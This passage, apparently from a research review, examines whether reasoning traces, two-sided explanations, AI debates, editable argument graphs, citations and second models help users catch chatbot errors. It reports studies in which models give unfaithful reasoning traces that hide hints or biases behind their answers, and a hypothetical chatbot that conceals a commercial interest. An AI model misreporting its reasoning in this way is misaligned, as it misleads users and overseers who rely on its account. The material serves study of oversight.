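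They also generated many traces for each question. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once, but the other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in formatting or metadata. This is a good argument against calling every trace that omits a hint a false account. It helps users less, because they normally see one trace and can't tell what is missing from it.

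Another kind of test removes steps from the trace to see whether the answer depends on them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared 16 models on sentiment and mathematics questions. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus needed fewer than 18% of their written steps, while o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason through reinforcement learning, needed 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. When the figure is low, a user who finds a flaw in one step often can't conclude that the answer depended on it. A low figure does not prove that the steps are false, since a capable model may be able to fill in a missing step or answer an easy question without any.

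Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, on naturally worded questions, models justified answers without disclosing a systematic bias behind them, or used clearly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models still did this, but less often than other models.

### Using an argument that is valid but unfaithful

A trace can be wrong about how a model reached its answer and still contain a sound argument for that answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a trace is valid from whether it is faithful. For example, a model might recall the factors of 8,633 from its training data and then write out a search that never took place. The account of the search would be false, but multiplying 89 by 97 would still prove that 8,633 is not prime.

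Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the person can verify the answer. They note that people also reach conclusions quickly and justify them afterwards. Their argument is convincing when every step can be checked and the steps together settle the question. It also means that a faithful trace may be useless for checking. If the student's chatbot accurately reports that it took 31 March from a page it treated as current, she still has to find out whether the page is current.

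A valid argument does not show why the model made that argument rather than another. Suppose a chatbot recommends a savings account and gives three true reasons, but leaves out that the bank offering the account also runs the chatbot. A customer could verify all three reasons and never learn that the bank's interests had shaped the recommendation. This hardly matters for a question with a provable answer, but it matters a great deal for advice, where there are good arguments for several options and the selection of reasons can determine which one the user chooses.

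A hidden influence can also make two opinions look independent when they are not. Suppose the student tells the chatbot that her tutor thinks the deadline is 31 March, and the chatbot agrees because of that remark but cites past deadlines as its reason. She now seems to have two grounds for the date, but the chatbot's answer may only repeat her tutor's opinion. Young's results with the professor's opinion suggest that a trace would often not mention the tutor's influence.

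Faithfulness also matters more over time because, as Fok and Weld acknowledge, faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can and can't do. A student who learns that her chatbot relies on old pages can be wary of the next deadline it gives her, but an invented account of its reasoning could leave her with a wrong idea of its limits.

### The average effect of explanations

Reviews that combine many experiments find at most a modest benefit from explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied human-AI work more broadly in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combining more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when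 the AI was better, which suggests that people often overrode good advice or followed bad advice.

Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

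Compared with working alone, AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, the analysis was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The comparison also can't show whether people checked the answers better or mostly accepted more of them, as they did in the used-car experiment.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared people who saw an AI's output with an explanation to people who saw only the output. Across 27 articles, explanations improved task performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people accept more of a chatbot's answers,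 whether or not they were correct.

Haag also found no significant difference between the three main types of explanation: those that show which inputs mattered, those that show what change would alter the output, and those that give similar examples. These categories describe an explanation's form, so the result does not test Fok and Weld's claim about verification. Their examples show how much explanations of the same form can vary in usefulness. A reader can verify where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted biography, but can't verify that a reviewer liked a film from highlighted praise in the review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible in the next paragraph.

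## Arguments for and against, and reasoning users can change

Most chatbot explanations give only reasons for the answer, so users who doubt it have to think of objections themselves. Designers can supply objections by having a model argue against its own answer or having two models debate. They can also show evidence for several answers without choosing one, or let users edit the reasoning and see how the conclusion changes. People seem to resist wrong answers better when they see arguments on both sides than when they see only arguments for the answer. There is much less evidence that people who see both sides do better than they would with an ordinary chatbot that is usually right.

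### The case against a right answer

A *two-sided explanation* gives the case for an answer and the case against it. In the student's example, the case for 31 March might be that the university has set its deadline at the end of March for three years. The case against might be that the page with this date is from last year, which would prompt her to check the current page. But the model can raise that objection only if it detected that the page was old. Otherwise it may offer a general objection such as "deadlines sometimes change", which applies equally to correct dates. The same model usually writes both sides, so the case against is not an independent check.

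Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati include an example of such an explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave a model an exam question and an answer, and asked for up to 250 words each on why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect. The question was about an integral, and the answer, π²/4 − 2, was right. The model supported the answer with a derivation. To argue against it, the model listed mistakes that someone could make, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, but identified none in the derivation. A reader who knows calculus can learn something from that difference, but the two cases may look equally strong to anyone else.

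### A small test of two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues assigned high school graduates to five groups of 25. Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer.

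| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

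(Some figures in the last column differ slightly from what the acceptance rates imply, because the paper reports them separately.)

People who saw the case for and the case against an answer rejected 53.1% of the wrong answers, compared with 46.0% for those who saw the full trace and 45.8% for those who saw only the answer. Neither difference is statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that two-sided explanations work better than one-sided ones. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they saw only the case for them and 46.9% when they saw both cases (p = 0.017). Two-sided explanations also led to more correct judgments than the answer alone (p = 0.032).

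People could tell right answers from wrong ones just as well with the full trace as with the two-sided explanation, yet Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that only the two-sided explanation "genuinely improves" this ability. Their figures also show that people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with either summaries or two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, but Palod and colleagues write that only two-sided explanations had this effect.

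They also claim that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with a one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with both cases.

The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about seven percentage points compared with the trace, much as a general warning might. If acceptance rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation.

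Users' preferences would have been a poor basis for choosing between these designs. Participants most often found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer (83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for full traces), but the group that saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

### Debates between models

In a debate, one model argues for an answer and another, often a copy of it, argues for a rival answer. They respond to each other over several rounds, and a person decides which answer is right. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their own, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Debate could also help ordinary users, because each model replies to the other's arguments, including weak ones that might go unchallenged in a two-sided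 explanation.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In the others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate. Among sceptics, the gap was under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

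Because its side was chosen at random, the single adviser was wrong about half the time. This fairly tests whether people can resist a misleading expert, but most chatbots are right more often. The paper's breakdown implies that people with the single adviser were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% when it did not. If those rates held, a single adviser that was right in 70% of cases would do as well as the debate, and a more accurate one would do better. Sessions also took about 11 minutes on average, or $3.67 of a person's time at $20 an hour, and the student could find the current admissions page much faster.

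*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In it, 507 people judged one claim each under various arrangements. Those who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

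The gain from debate looks large partly because that group started below chance. Guessing at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92, which is too small to show that 57.6% is better than chance. Still, the debate corrected far more mistaken beliefs than it created, and people who felt sure afterwards were more often right. Among all participants who read debates on the claim they were judging, including those who later discussed it in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the roughly 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

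Letting another model decide is not a dependable alternative. In the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That drop could be due to chance.

The experiment closest to everyday chatbot use had less encouraging results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that an AI was usually but not always right. Each person answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and the AI's own answer was right on three of them. Everyone could question the AI, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

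Those who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer and did better when that answer was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned the second comparison. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit. The AI alone scored 75%, so always accepting its answers would have worked at least as well. Those who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. The models were from 2023, and current ones might write better arguments for the right answer, the wrong one, or both.

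### When a false claim gets equal time

A debate gives the false side as much space as the true one, which can lead people to abandon a right answer. Among participants with mainstream views in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the debates turned about 13% of initially right judgments into wrong ones and about 43% of initially wrong judgments into right ones. Overall accuracy in this group still rose, because more than a third of their first judgments were wrong.

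Debates would leave someone who already accepts a very accurate chatbot's answers with more wrong answers than before. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and the same switching rates apply, in 100 debates she would give up about 13 right answers and correct about two wrong ones. If she asked for a debate only about flagged answers, 40% of which were wrong, she would give up about eight right answers and correct 17 wrong ones. The real rates would surely differ, because the researchers chose claims that were hard to judge, and the false side of an easy question should be less convincing. Still, the calculation is a good reason to offer debates selectively instead of attaching one to every answer.

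Presentation can also help the wrong side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Persuasive styles of argument moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Judges were also right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so a two-sided explanation could favour whichever case comes first. However, the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the correct side spoke second may have been harder to judge.

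### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a different approach, called *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system can rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. The user picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it, or for the evidence that favours it over a particular rival. A diagnostic system of this kind might list diseases A and C as the likeliest and let the doctor examine the evidence on each, instead of telling the doctor that the patient has A. The tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) takes pictures of skin and shows the evidence for and against different cancer diagnoses.

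Giving evidence for and against each hypothesis is meant to help users rely on evidence instead of a verdict. In an early test, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024, *Towards the New XAI*) asked people to sort houses into low, medium and high prices. People were more accurate and relied less on the AI when it gave them this evidence than when it gave a recommendation, though underreliance rose slightly.

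A second test, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no benefit. In it, 375 people used 20 characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

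| Help from the AI | Average error |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 |

Evidence on request, the version closest to Miller's proposal, came last, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The AI scored 0.178, only slightly better than people without help, so its evidence could add little. Also, only 57 of the 91 people who had to ask for the evidence opened it in every round. When they explained their decisions afterwards, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. Kornowicz suggests that they may have left some of the thinking to the system, which the design was supposed to prevent.

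Accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of errors people make. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present than people without AI did. Those who saw evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people without AI, though they took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

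Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, and in a criminal investigation it could lead to more false matches. But the shift is not always a fault. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so with a lower threshold they would have missed fewer themes but raised more false alarms. The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

A system can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict, as Danry and colleagues have proposed. Rather than telling the student that the deadline is 31 March, the chatbot could ask, "The last three deadlines were at the end of March. Is that enough to know this year's?" The question draws attention to the weak step and gives her no date to accept. This should work best when the flaw is in the reasoning, because she can find it by thinking. She can't work out the new date that way, though the question may prompt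 her to look it up. The wording also matters, because a leading question such as "Isn't that a reliable guide?" still conveys a verdict.

Leaving out the model's final answer is a disadvantage when that answer would have been right. When Bo and colleagues left it out, people followed less of the model's correct advice on logic questions, as well as less of its incorrect advice.

### An argument the user can edit

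In all these designs, a user can disagree with a reason but can't see how much the conclusion depends on it. An *argument graph* shows this. Each argument is a point, and links show which arguments support or attack others. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule then adjusts each argument's score based on the arguments for and against it.

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes how Freedman and colleagues used such graphs to check claims with language models. In these argumentative language models, the model supplies the arguments, but the rule computes the claim's final score. A person can contest the result by changing a base score or adding an argument.

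One common rule is called DF-QuAD. If the arguments attacking a claim have strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and those supporting it have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the rule first works out which side is stronger:

**balance = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…**

A side with no arguments counts as 1. The rule then moves the claim's base score up or down:

**score = base + (1 − base) × balance, if the balance is positive**

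**score = base + base × balance, if the balance is negative**

Suppose the claim "applications close on 31 March" starts at 0.5. The three past deadlines support it with a strength of 0.8, and a report that the university is revising its calendar attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The balance is (1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The student thinks that past deadlines are weak evidence about this one and lowers the support to 0.2. The balance becomes (1 − 0.4) − (1 − 0.2) = −0.2, and the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the system treats claims that score above 0.5 as true, her edit has reversed its conclusion.

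She could reach the same result by giving a reason instead of changing the number. If she attacks the supporting argument with "a new calendar makes old deadlines a poor guide", at a strength of 0.75, the rule lowers the supporting argument from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The claim again scores 0.4, but now anyone looking at the graph can see why she objected and can attack her argument in turn.

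### What an edit guarantees

Yin and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD and several similar rules, edits change a claim's score in a predictable direction as long as the graph has no loops. Weakening an argument that supports the claim, or strengthening one that attacks it, can never raise the claim's score, provided that the argument affects the claim by only one route. An argument with no route to the claim has no effect on it.

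A chatbot's replies offer no such guarantee, since it may change its answer after a mistaken objection or repeat it after a sound one. Reasoning traces can omit whatever produced the answer. The graph avoids part of this problem because the visible arguments and the rule produce the score, but it does not show why the model chose those arguments or gave one of them 0.8.

None of this shows who is right. If the deadline really were 31 March, the same edit would still lower the true claim's score to 0.4. The rule also doesn't account for arguments that come from the same source. If the model added a second supporting argument of 0.8 that only repeated last year's page, the original score would rise from 0.7 to 0.78, though the student would have no more evidence than before.

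Yin and colleagues also study the reverse problem, in which a user names the score she wants and an algorithm finds changes that would produce it. The algorithm adjusts the weights on the links, which set how much each argument affects the one it supports or attacks. In the deadline example, halving the weight of the supporting link would bring the claim from 0.7 to exactly 0.5. The algorithm identifies the links to which the score is most sensitive. Here, a small change in the supporting link's weight moves the score twice as far as the same change in the attacking link's weight.

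Choosing a conclusion first and then adjusting the reasons to fit makes good sense for a film recommender, one of their main examples. Someone who cares more about the acting than the themes is the authority on her own taste, so the system should adapt to her. For a question of fact, the same method would be a way to rationalise a mistake. They tested the algorithm on artificial graphs, so their results show that it can reach a chosen score but don't show whether editing helps people judge answers.

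For factual questions, an editable graph is probably most useful for finding where the user and the AI disagree. The student and the chatbot agree about the last three deadlines but not about whether those dates predict the next one, and she can settle that by opening this year's admissions page.

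## Sources, second opinions and other outside checks

The student can use this year's admissions page to correct the chatbot's answer because the page does not depend on anything the chatbot read or wrote. Most outside checks are less independent. AI search tools usually link to sources, but the linked pages often don't support the claims, and few users open them. Looking further doesn't reliably lead people to more correct answers, partly because a second website or model can repeat the first one's mistake.

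### How an answer gets its links

When an AI search tool receives a question, software searches the web and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input. The model then writes an answer and attaches links to some of its sentences. These links can fail the user in four ways: a claim may have no link, the link may lead to a source that doesn't exist, the source may not support the claim, or the user may never open it. The student's link had none of the first three problems, but it still misled her because the page was from last year.

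A link also doesn't prove that the model used the page. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. They suggest that the model may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for links that fit. They couldn't tell from their data which of these happens, and a user can't tell from a link either.

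### Missing and made-up sources

Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put mental health questions to three free products in June and July 2026. ChatGPT gave no sources in 14.5% of its answers, AI Overviews gave none in 7.1%, and Perplexity gave none in 0.3%. Adding "List your Sources." to an English question raised the average number of citations from 16.6 to 19.9, and nearly all of the increase came from ChatGPT. Answers in some other languages lacked sources more often. ChatGPT gave none in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and AI Overviews gave none in 30% of its answers in Hindi, though each of these two figures is based on only 30 answers.

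AI answers may also lack sources where people need them most. Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI overview for 96.4% of them. The overview had no source for 6.4% of low-risk questions, 8.1% of medium-risk questions and 17.6% of high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies.

Question length probably explains part of this. Questions that produced an overview without sources averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the rest, and few people type that much into a search box. Among single questions of up to 44 words, the overall share without sources fell from 9.4% to 5.8%, and high-risk questions stood out less.

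Even an overview with links can leave much of its text unlinked. Across all the overviews, 20.8% of statements were factual claims without a link. Biswas and Lin found a similar gap in chatbot conversations, where answers appealed to authority far more often than they gave a web address.

Made-up sources now seem to be a smaller problem, at least for systems that can search. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that nearly all the citations were real. The exception was GLM-5.1, whose made-up citations were mostly clinical trial identification numbers. A made-up source is also the easiest failure to catch, because anyone who follows the reference finds nothing there.

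### Sources that do not support the claim

A citation to a real page that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because the user has to read the page. Audits from 2025 and 2026 report widely different rates of such citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025) covers AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search at length before writing a report. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports an audit by Xu and colleagues of AI Overviews on non-medical questions. The table compares these results with those for biomedical agents and health overviews.

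| Audit | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Deep research tools | Citation accuracy of 40–80% |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | About 11% without sufficient support |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 real citations by biomedical agents | 37.4% fully support the claim, 46.7% partly, 15.9% not at all |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 linked statements in health overviews | About 57% supported |

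Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as support. The biomedical agents score 84% if partial support is enough, but 37% if it isn't. The results also depend on who or what judges support. The automated classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used found support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements, while people found it for 67%. The 57% in the table is corrected for the classifier's strictness, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Health questions are also harder than those Xu and colleagues used.

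Some of the failures are more than technicalities. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview said to keep the child awake. None of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

Agnoli and colleagues found practically no relationship between how well an overview's statements were supported and how accurate the overview was (a correlation of 0.01). A language model graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with no sources scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2% for overviews with sources. The presence of a link is therefore a very poor sign of whether an answer is right, and the link's value depends on someone opening it.

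### Links that nobody opens

Few people click on the sources cited in AI answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an overview (26%) than one without (16%).

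This data is observational, so it can't prove that the overviews caused the difference, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type and length of the search. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three links in each overview, so the true click rate may be somewhat higher. A low rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, since many searches aren't worth checking.

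*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a small study in which 12 students judged whether answers from nine AI assistants were accurate. Even though their task was to judge accuracy, the rates at which they clicked on references or hovered over them stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

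People open evidence much more often when it is already on the page. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with two documents that the AI had used, shown beside it in closed boxes. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In the earlier experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, people clicked on sources in only about a quarter of cases. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but in the 2026 study the participants' whole task was to assess the AI, and they had little other information to use.

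Seeing a written explanation made people less likely to open every document. Among those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation.

A link corrects an error only if none of these failures occurs, so the weakest stage limits how much improving the others can help. Suppose that 930 of 1,000 wrong answers have a link, and that half of the linked pages would expose the error. If users open 1% of the links, and 37% of those who see a page that exposes the error end up with the right answer (the rate among people who clicked when Theta was wrong), the links correct about two of the 1,000 errors. If every linked page exposed the error, the links would correct only three or four. If users instead opened two-thirds of the links, and half of the pages still exposed the error, the links would correct about 115.

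### What people gain by checking

Offering people a way to verify an answer may do little unless they use it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) had 477 people put a question to a health assistant that always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and some could click the button if they wished. The rest had no way to verify the answer.

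McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an account of the study from Penn State, that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. They may have been more doubtful from the start, but that can't explain the effect on people who had to click.

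Since the assistant was never right, the experiment can't show whether the button helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. With an ordinary chatbot, most checks would confirm the answer, so a good verification tool should sometimes raise trust.

Warren and colleagues included both right and wrong answers, and their results are more encouraging. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of its right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, a difference (discernment) of about 38 percentage points. If these rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would use about 70 of every 100 verdicts, and about 5% of the verdicts they used would be wrong, compared with 10% of all verdicts. They would set aside the other 30 for more research, including 24 that were right.

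Sorting answers this way is useful, but every group had the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the sorting the documents caused. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge the documents, and took statistics as a sign of a trustworthy source.

When people have to find their own evidence, the benefits are less clear. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could use any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. People who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more often right. Visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy.

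Yazan and colleagues found that consulting further AI sources predicted accuracy only when the first chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, neither AI sources nor web searches were detectably associated with accuracy, so the study doesn't show that a second AI catches errors better than a web search. The second AI seems mainly to have reassured people about right answers they might otherwise have rejected. That reduces underreliance, which is useful, but it isn't what most people want from a check. Participants chose how much to look up, so these results are correlations.

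The choice of questions helps explain why searching did so little. The researchers picked topics on which online sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. For example, bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, but the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants. Someone who looked this up could easily find the same mistake. This makes the experiment a hard but fair test of web search, since chatbots that search the web can pick up errors in the same way.

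Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked its answers this way, but those who generally trusted chatbots less checked more. A friendlier chatbot, which used emojis and praised the question, led people to agree with more of its wrong answers.

An earlier study, *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), found almost no link between checking and being right. In the study, 22 people each answered four health questions using web search, a chatbot or both. Across the 88 sessions, the correlation between verifying in at least one way and giving the right answer was 0.03. People were right in 77% of sessions with web search alone, 76% with the chatbot alone and 47% with both.

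People used both tools more often on the two harder questions, so the last figure doesn't mean that using both did harm. The questions were whether antioxidants help with female infertility and whether traction helps with lower back pain. Neither treatment works, according to reviews of the medical evidence. Before searching, 64% and 59% of participants answered correctly, mostly by guessing. Afterwards, 36% and 14% did, while their average confidence rose from about 2 to more than 5 on a seven-point scale.

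To verify information, people most often judged a source by its origin, such as the name of the website. They less often compared sources to see whether they agreed. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources, so current tools might well do better. But the study shows that searching can lead people from an uncertain guess to a wrong answer they feel confident about.

A verification tool may also affect how well people judge claims without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes measuring this by having people practise with a tool and then, after a delay, judge new claims unaided. Trattner cites a four-week study in which people judged claims better with an AI's help, but the unaided judgments they made before each session did not detectably improve.

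### How much agreement is worth

Whether a second opinion helps depends on how often it repeats the first one's errors. Let q be the chance that the first answer is right, r the share of right answers that the second system agrees with, and s the share of wrong answers that it repeats. Then:

**chance of error after agreement = (1 − q)·s / (q·r + (1 − q)·s)**

Suppose one AI system gives 1,000 answers, 90% of them right, and a second system agrees with 90% of the right ones. The table compares the results when the second system repeats 5% of the wrong answers and when it repeats 60%.

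| | Repeats 5% of errors | Repeats 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right answer | 810 | 810 |
| Agrees with a wrong answer | 5 | 60 |
| **Chance of error after agreement** | **0.6%** | **6.9%** |
| Disagrees with a right answer | 90 | 90 |
| Disagrees with a wrong answer | 95 | 40 |
| **Chance of error after disagreement** | **51%** | **31%** |

Without any check, the chance of error is 10%. Agreement from the first kind of system cuts it to 0.6%, which is low enough for most purposes. Agreement from the second kind cuts it only to 6.9%, though in both cases the user would see two systems giving the same answer. If the checking system repeated 90% of errors, it would agree with wrong answers as often as right ones, and its agreement would carry no information.

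A checking system exposes a share 1 − s of the errors, which is the d in the rule for when a check is worthwhile. d is 95% for the first, more independent checking system and 40% for the second. Disagreement is informative in both cases, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. Even with the more independent system, the original answer is right in almost half of the disagreements.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

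When two language models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

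The 60% here covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 60% in the table is a value of s, which covers every question the first model got wrong, including those the second got right. If the second model also misses half of the questions the first got wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the first model's, s is 30%. With the other numbers unchanged, an answer both models agree on would then have a 3.6% chance of being wrong.

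More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, possibly because better models solve the easy questions and still get the same misleading ones wrong. So a stronger second model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to match the first model's.

In some fields, models' errors overlap even more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

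Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things that determine how often models share an error. If two models accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the false claims they see, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

**share of false claims both accept = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂))**

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two models with independent errors would both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the models' written answers, the overlap rises to 2.1%, about four times as much. Their 15 models made far more errors than this example assumes, and both models in a typical pair accepted the same 13.3% of the false claims.

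Asking a model from a different family, meaning one that another company built separately, is a common suggestion but a weak guarantee of an independent opinion. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results may not carry over exactly to written answers. But in a comparison of 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on errors by only about two percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy.

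### Ranking the checks

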